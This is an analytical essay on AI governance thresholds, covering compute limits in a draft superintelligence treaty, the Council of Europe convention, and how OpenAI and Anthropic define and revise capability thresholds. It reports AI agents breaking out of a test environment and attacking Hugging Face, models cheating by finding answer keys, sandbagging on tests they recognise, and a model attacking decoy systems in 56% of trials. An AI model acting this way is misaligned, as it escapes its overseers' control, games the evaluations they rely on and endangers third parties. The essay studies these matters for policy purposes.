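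Agreement would be harder to reach on AI, though, because governments may disagree even on whether a compute threshold should go up or down. Parties to the Montreal Protocol broadly wanted less of each substance, so they argued mainly about how fast to cut.

The chemical schedules are harder to copy. A molecule has an exact structure, and a laboratory can compare a sample with it, as the OPCW's laboratories did after Salisbury. There is no comparable way to check whether a model gives "real help" in making a biological weapon, because the result depends on the test, the skill of the people using the model and any fine-tuning. Governments could describe the capability in general terms, but they would then have to agree on whether a model met the description as well as whether the capability belonged on the list. Even with exact definitions, the chemical schedules did not cover the agent used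 to poison Navalny.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a closer precedent, because its members have tried to list a software capability. In December 2013, they agreed to control systems for creating and delivering "intrusion software", which they defined by what it does, such as evading security tools and making a computer run someone else's instructions. Security researchers objected that the controls would also restrict the tools and information they used to find and repair flaws. American officials proposed a rule in 2015 but abandoned it after heavy criticism. In December 2017, the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The correction took four years even though Russia and the West could still agree on changes at the time.

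A general ban like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention could protect an AI treaty against an outdated list. For example, it could prohibit using any AI system to develop weapons of mass destruction, whatever the system's training compute. This would cover someone who deliberately misused a small, unlisted model. It would do less about a developer who intended no harm but released a model that others could misuse or that escaped human control. The chemical ban depends on intent, and quantity is evidence of intent because a large stock of nerve agent is very hard to explain innocently. Having a powerful general-purpose model is weaker evidence, because such a model has thousands of legitimate uses.

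A general ban on dangerous models would therefore have to refer to foreseeable harm as well as intent. The EU's 2026 ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images already does this by covering general image generators whose providers lack reasonable safeguards. Officials can recognise a prohibited image when a system produces one, but they can't safely test a model's ability to help with a biological weapon by letting someone build one. They would have to rely on indirect tests, and developers could dispute the results.

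## Thresholds in proposed AI treaties

The first binding international treaty on AI contains no compute threshold. Researchers have proposed stricter treaties that include one, and the most detailed draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Such a limit has to keep falling as training methods improve, or developers will be able to build the prohibited systems without exceeding it. The draft lets an international official lower the limit overnight, but either the United States or China could undo the change a month later.

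### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries outside Europe can join. The European Parliament voted 455 to 101 for the EU to join, but the Council of the EU still had to approve the decision when the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported the vote.

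The Council of Europe's AI convention has no numerical threshold. It requires each state to take measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how likely the harm is. This wording has no number that can go out of date, but developers can't tell from it whether the rules will cover a particular model, and two countries can reach different answers about the same model.

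According to EU Monitor, states that join the convention will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which will consider amendments and recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. Any precise threshold would probably have to come from national law.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but it does not seem to have produced an agreed definition or threshold.

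### A draft ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe, which they expect could take decades. They accept that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today and describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

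The draft sets four rules for training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A developer who plans to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first disclose the code, the data and the expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train a model further if it existed before the agreement.

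The last rule exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can limit their further development.

The main limit was low even in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, took about three times as much compute as the limit, and training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, partly as a buffer against better training methods. They would have preferred to limit capability directly, but accept compute as the available proxy.

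A separate hardware limit requires any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

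### Who could change the limits

An Executive Council would set policy, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement day to day, led by a Director-General whom the Council would appoint to a four-year term and could dismiss.

The technical body could propose a new limit, and either Council member could veto it. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change a training limit, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. That change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it.

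Suppose researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, and the Director-General responds on 1 March by lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If China refuses to approve the change, the limit returns to 10^24 on 31 March, even though the new method still works. It is unclear whether the Director-General could then make the same change again.

Requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues say, but it would also make it harder to lower a limit that had become too high. If the two governments disagreed about lowering the limit, the old one would stay in place while training became more efficient. A treaty could reverse this default by including a yearly reduction that takes effect unless both governments agree to suspend it, but the draft doesn't include one.

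Other states would have less say than they have under the chemical weapons, ozone or export-control agreements. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore. The Council could amend the main text by consensus, without the ratification that such changes usually require. It would have to hold a review conference with all members only every three years. A state that objected to a new limit could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

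The proposal keeps the Council small so that few governments have to agree on a change. Other powerful states are expected to join eventually. Each new member would make the Council more representative but add another veto.

### Using tests to choose a new limit

The technical body would need evidence for a new limit. Under the draft, it could test models trained within the rules, including those trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could do what had previously taken 10^24, the body would know that training had become more efficient despite the agreement. It could also check whether better prompting had made old models more capable.

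*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a similar use of tests in its plan for a global "pause button", a system that would prevent training above a compute limit. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling but concentrates on how to revise it. It proposes that an expert panel review the limit regularly and that regulators have the power to change it quickly. Its example is the European Commission's power to change the EU threshold, which the Commission has apparently not yet used.

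The proposal rejects tests as the trigger for a pause, because a test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. But it would use a broad set of capability tests to adjust the compute limit. When a model matched earlier results with less compute, the panel would know how far to lower the limit.

For example, suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the best model trained with that much compute scores 70% on the tests. If another developer then reaches 70% with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the panel would cut the limit to below 2 × 10^24 FLOP to keep the same capability out of reach. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

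The evidence would come from a model that someone had already trained, probably legally. The panel would therefore need to track a level of performance well below the dangerous one, so that it still had time to act after an unexpected result. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify which tests would be suitable. Even so, comparing how much compute models needed to reach the same score is a better basis for a decision than a general estimate of progress, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on exactly when a model becomes dangerous.

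### How far the limit has to fall

The draft aims to keep a capability out of reach, so its limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, the rule is:

limit after *t* years = starting limit ÷ *g*^*t*

At a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years:

10^24 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

When the limit is lowered, the maximum size of an undeclared cluster has to shrink too. Otherwise, a cluster that needed two years to reach the original limit would reach the new one in three days. The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip performance, and its last column shows the largest undeclared cluster that would still take two years to reach the limit.

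| Years after the start | Training limit, in FLOP | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Permitted cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 0.07 |

Within three years, a single H100 would have to be declared. Shortly after the fourth year, the ban would cover training runs that originally needed no approval.

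The hardware limit would also cover much cheaper machines. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same prices, a 243rd of their computing power, roughly that of a good gaming graphics card, would cost about $2,000. If chips' operations per dollar also kept doubling every two years, the cost would fall below $400.

The number of possible hiding places would grow just as quickly. AI chips with the combined power of 1.6 million H100s could form at most 100,000 clusters of 16. After five years, the same chips could form 24 million units at the new limit. Most chips are in large data centres, so the real number of sites would be far smaller, but inspectors would also have to consider ordinary consumer computers.

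Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their starting limit of 16 chips is therefore already ambitious. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be wrong to try.

### Why the draft restricts research

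A treaty could instead slow efficiency gains by restricting research. If this reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 20%, the limit would need to fall only to 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years, and the permitted cluster to about six H100s. Inspectors could still concentrate on data centres.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A technical body could lower a limit on schedule to keep up with perfectly regular progress, but it might have no warning of a new design. A different approach to AI that needed little computing power would be worse, because the treaty's limits would hardly affect it.

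The draft would therefore restrict research into four things:

- training methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, or of evading the compute limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities. The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Officials would then have another list to keep up to date, and a new line of research could go unrestricted until they added it.

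By contrast, a separate list would name approved methods, and developers using more than 10^22 FLOP could use only those. A new method would be prohibited until the technical body approved it. If the body were slow, developers would have to go without useful methods, but no new method would escape the treaty's restrictions. Few lists in existing AI law have this advantage.

Enforcing the research rules would be difficult. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential, so tracking them might be possible. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting much attention.

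### When limits on compute could stop working

Barnett uses a version of this treaty to ask whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later, and argues that at some point they probably could not. He counts continued efficiency gains among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn a better method. Weaknesses in chip monitoring, by contrast, could be repaired.

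The time this takes depends heavily on the rate of progress. Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. A graphics card with the power in the last row of the table could perform about 10^21 FLOP in a year, so training would have to become a million times as efficient before one card could do it in that time. That would take about 13 years if efficiency tripled every year, 6 years if it grew tenfold every year and 34 years if it grew by 50% every year. The calculation assumes that progress can continue that far, which nobody has shown. Scher and colleagues argue that there is plenty of room for improvement, because humans learn from far less data than AI models do. But a method that needs less data may not need proportionally less computation.

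Barnett thinks restraint could fail earlier, once a developer trains a dangerous model by any means. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights might fit in about a terabyte, and the developer will have made many copies during training. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would then have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model, and lowering the training limit would no longer help.

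Distributed training could make a treaty harder to verify even without efficiency gains. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. One possible defence is to restrict how much data can leave a group of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but not to take part in training elsewhere.

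Such methods may also arrive too late. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as counters built into chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Over those five and a half to eight years, a threefold yearly gain would require the training limit to fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600. Physical inspections could begin much sooner, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but they require governments to open sensitive sites to foreigners.

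Barnett reaches his conclusion by assuming that states want to be highly certain nobody is cheating, that restraint has to be global, and that dangerous systems will need large clusters for some time yet. A government that only wanted to slow most developers could accept more undetected training and keep a compute limit for longer. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which makes his argument for tracking chips early more convincing than any particular forecast of when limits will fail. Tracking is also useful for milder rules, and governments could start it without agreeing to halt anything.

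### Errors, harmless computing and the technical body's power

A mistaken estimate of efficiency gains could quickly make the limit far too high or too low. If the technical body assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true figure was tenfold, after two years the limit would be 11 times too high to prevent the capability. The reverse error would make it 11 times too low, and the body would ban harmless models. Past rates may also be a poor guide to progress under the treaty, because researchers achieved them when they could publish freely and run large experiments. Progress would probably be slower under a ban, but nobody knows by how much.

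Even a limit based on a correct estimate would restrict some harmless work, because it has to be low enough to constrain the most efficient developer. A university using an older method might need 10^22 FLOP to train a weak, harmless model, and that would exceed the limit by the fifth year of the example. The Director-General could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to a veto, but each exemption would require judging what else the model might be able to do.

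The limit on clusters has a similar problem because it depends on computing power, regardless of use. Scher and colleagues say it would cover every supercomputer, including those used for work unrelated to AI. Military and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to admit inspectors. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but other governments might then trust the results less.

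The most serious objection concerns the technical body's power. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds a training limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Member states could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. If the Director-General lowered the limit, a legal training run could therefore become possible grounds for an attack the same day. The draft requires any such action to be necessary and proportionate, but it has no transition period for runs already under way.

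The American and Chinese vetoes would restrain the Director-General over time, but they could not block an emergency change during its first 30 days, and other states would have no veto. A short grace period for declared runs that inspectors were already monitoring would reduce the danger of a sudden change. It would also encourage developers to start large runs before an expected reduction in the threshold, so inspectors would need the power to pause any run that looked dangerous. The draft already gives the technical body that power for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

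## Developers' capability thresholds and disputes over whether a model has crossed them

California and the EU both rely on thresholds that AI companies write themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable levels for four named risks. Lawmakers and the code's drafters chose the risks, but each company decides what a model has to be able to do before it counts as dangerous, tests the model and announces the result. It can also revise its thresholds without a regulator's approval.

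The companies had such policies before the laws existed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is the company's own policy. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the code. The newer document borrows heavily from that policy, and its highest tier for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording as the policy's "Critical" level. But it leaves out the policy's explicit instruction to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore drop that instruction without changing the document it publishes to comply with the law.

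### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

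OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage.

Applying these criteria shortened the list:

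- Persuasion left the framework altogether. OpenAI argued that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of its dangers need solutions from society as a whole. The company would handle them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical levels. It pointed out that much of the necessary information is classified and that fissile material is hard to get.
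- OpenAI split up the old category of model autonomy. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list but moved self-replication and long unsupervised operation to the research categories.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, but only the full board can reverse it. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without consulting the group. No outsider has to agree to a change, and OpenAI doesn't promise to announce one in advance.

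Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revised framework's clearer categories and new attention to models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version removed that level and allowed the company to release models rated High with sufficient safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned that the published change log was incomplete, so readers had to compare the two versions to see what had changed.

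European rules partly reversed OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the code's four risks, so OpenAI had to include it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the company calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for this risk, although it does for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The lack of tiers falls short of the code's requirement for measurable levels, unless the fuller version of the framework goes further. OpenAI has published only a summary.

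### The revision OpenAI expected before a Critical model

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to make another update before any of its models reached a Critical level. It doesn't seem to have made one.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its safety framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described this as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI named its first Critical model, and the announcement still linked to the framework's April 2025 update.

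OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several new practices. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. These practices may protect people better than a new definition would. Still, OpenAI had apparently not published a third version of the framework 19 months after the second. It had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review doesn't have to lead to a revision.

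Outsiders also can't be sure who now does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that separate senior staff are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Specialists may judge their own subjects better, but they could find it harder to assess a model that combines moderate abilities in several fields.

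### Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023: to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

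Version 3.0 replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and recommendations for the whole industry. A separate appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

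Anthropic regards safety as a collective problem because one company's restraint does little if others carry on. That is fair, but it was equally true in 2023, and the original commitment to pause was valuable mainly because it would have applied when pausing was expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

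Under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic's board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on the day it took effect, so the public seems to have had no advance notice.

Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in under five months, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July. Some of these changes strengthened outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 authorised the Trust to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In April, Anthropic also replaced a roadmap goal of launching ambitious research projects with more detailed goals, because it had launched those projects. A company can quickly update a policy made of goals, but outsiders have a harder time telling when the company has broken it.

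### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of a company deciding that a model had crossed its highest threshold. It took less than a month:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
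| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It names Astra as its first Critical model |
| 3 September | It releases Astra, with limits on cyber uses |

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published its finding faster than any legislature or agency could have. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and results from the previous few days.

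OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents evidence from tests and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

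These are serious abilities, but the definition requires "many" critical systems, and the published results cover only a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. A stricter reader could have concluded that OpenAI hadn't yet shown that its model had crossed the threshold. The company may have had other evidence, and it was probably right to be cautious.

Results from a more specialised model later made the judgement look more plausible. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that OpenAI had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. OpenAI also claimed to have developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

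Whether OpenAI followed its own rule in August is less certain. The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and continued the rest. That was consistent with the rule if a model that "cannot be ruled out" as Critical is not yet Critical, or if the new controls already met the required standard. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the company never officially classified Astra as Critical while still considering its safeguards inadequate.

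### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic reached the opposite result for biological and chemical weapons, judging that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons of either kind. It made this judgment even though it stated in the model's system card, a report of test results dated 9 June 2026, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

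Both statements can be true, because a model might save an experienced team months of work on a known pathogen without helping it create a new one. But "significant" help and "novel" weapons are matters of degree, so a small change in how assessors interpret either word could change the result. Few people are well qualified to judge, and much of the evidence would be unsafe to publish.

Comparing this with Astra shows how much depends on how a developer treats doubt. OpenAI acted on the possibility that its model had reached Critical before it was convinced that it had. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. A precautionary classification protects the public if the tests have missed something, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do than a demonstrated crossing. A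 regulator who counts crossings therefore needs to know which ones a company has demonstrated and which it has assumed.

### Why testers reach different answers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would exceed it under two of the three scoring rules.

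There is no obviously correct way to score an attempt in which a model finds the answer key. Counting it as a success exaggerates the model's ability, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task if it had found no shortcut. In cybersecurity, finding an unintended way in can be the skill assessors want to measure.

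Comparing models with humans becomes unreliable as tasks grow longer. METR had already warned in May that its tasks couldn't support dependable measurements above 16 hours. Timing a single 270-hour task would take a skilled person nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and a reliable average would require several people. OpenAI's definitions also rely on comparisons that get harder to reproduce each year, as fewer people work without AI. They compare the help a model gives would-be weapon makers with the tools available in 2021, and the help it gives OpenAI's own researchers with what those researchers could do in 2024.

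Tests also stop being informative once models can complete every task in them. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, doesn't show how much more it can do. Companies can write harder tests, as OpenAI did, but outsiders usually can't run a company's internal tests or compare the results with another company's. Revising tests also makes results harder to compare over time. Within three weeks of release, OpenAI had updated some of its tests of whether Astra behaves as intended, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026).

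A low score is hard to interpret too. Developers often find better tools and instructions for a model after its release, so OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower limit on what the model can do. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability, which is a form of sandbagging. OpenAI responds by looking for ways round this or by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

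A model that recognises it is being tested can also distort tests of behaviour. OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or it may have learned to spot decoys, which would produce the same result.

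### The randomised trial with novices

The gap between tests and real harm is widest in biology, where a model can answer expert questions correctly but a novice using it may still fail at laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of those with AI assistance, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

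The two groups had similar success rates, but the percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the comparison. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better. The results are therefore compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate or reducing it. They do give good reason to doubt that the models made success likely for most beginners.

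The participants used models from mid-2025, which were well behind the frontier by the time of publication, so the trial can't show what Astra or Mythos 5 would do for a novice. It also doesn't bear directly on Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5, which concerned novel weapons and well-resourced groups. It is closer to OpenAI's High level for biology, which a model reaches if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known weapon.

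Repeating the study with current models would be worth the cost, preferably with several hundred participants. But it would take months to run and analyse, and developers would probably have released better models by then. Thresholds that depend on this kind of evidence will always be based on older models, which is a strong argument for precautionary classification in biology.

### Proposals for common thresholds

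Companies' thresholds also differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's review of 12 company policies, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. The paper then compares how three leading companies' policies treat cyber capabilities. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, because version 2.2 postponed the decision and version 3.0 dropped the category. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

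Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that every company would have to meet and outsiders could audit. Companies could still adopt stricter thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would base the minimum on expected harm. For each way of causing harm, this is:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to an AI model is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, added up over all the ways of causing harm. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, of which $200 million is due to the model.

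They then multiply by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public programming interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for openly published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If restricting access to vetted customers reduced the factor to 0.2, the model in this example would add $40 million of harm a year instead of $200 million. A company could therefore meet the common minimum by limiting access to a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's definitions, limiting access would not change the model's level.

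Expected harm is the right quantity in principle because it is what regulators care about, but nobody can measure most of the inputs. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. The paper's success rates and release factors are its own illustrative assumptions, and the best public evidence of models' cyber abilities comes from simulated networks, which don't show how often real attacks would succeed. A company and its critics could put different but defensible numbers into the formula and reach opposite conclusions. They would at least have to state those numbers, which would make their disagreement easier to examine than one about the meaning of "significant".

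For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. They use the formula only to identify what researchers still need to find out.

For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose that an assessor choose a measure of AI progress, work out its usual rate of improvement, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This doesn't require an estimate of harm. They argue that it would cover what all three companies mean by their thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement already includes a similar test. A model reaches that level if it causes a full generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

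If a capability index has been rising by one point a month, a fivefold acceleration would make it rise by five points a month. An auditor with access to the index could see the change without knowing anything about the company's internal methods, which makes this the most practical of the three proposals.

However, it would detect rapid progress late. One large jump could be chance, so the auditor would have to wait for several months of results while the rapid progress continued. OpenAI calls its speed test a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with an earlier indicator, the existence of a research agent better than any human scientist. An index based on released models would also miss acceleration inside a company that did not release its best model. If models were close to the maximum score on the underlying tests, measured progress might slow down while real progress sped up.

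The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the auditor recalculated the usual rate of progress every year, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too and never trigger a crossing. A baseline fixed in 2024 avoids this, but progress due to larger computers or more researchers could then count as a crossing, even if AI had contributed little. For a minimum that only triggers closer inspection, counting too much progress would be better than counting too little.

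### Leaving revision to developers

Developers see new capabilities first and can act on them at once. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them, whereas the European Commission had apparently not changed its compute threshold nearly two years after France asked for a review. Companies can also describe dangers in more detail than legislators usually would, and correct a bad definition without waiting for new legislation. A law fixing the 2023 list might have kept outdated categories or discouraged companies from adding new ones.

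Developers can also weaken a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Declaring that a model has crossed one burdens the company. After 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. It also delayed training and release. A company that classifies its own model therefore has a reason to find that the model falls just short of the threshold. A Critical rating may impress security customers, which gives companies some incentive to find the opposite, but that would hardly apply to biological weapons.

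Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are sensible limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's change went further because no particular rival had yet forced the company to give up its commitment to pause. Common minimum thresholds would reduce this pressure only if an outside body could enforce them, and Anterola and colleagues accept that no such body exists yet.

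OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. Journalists and regulators can then compare the versions, but this check is limited because a company could weaken a threshold and release a model under the weaker threshold before publishing the change and its reasons.

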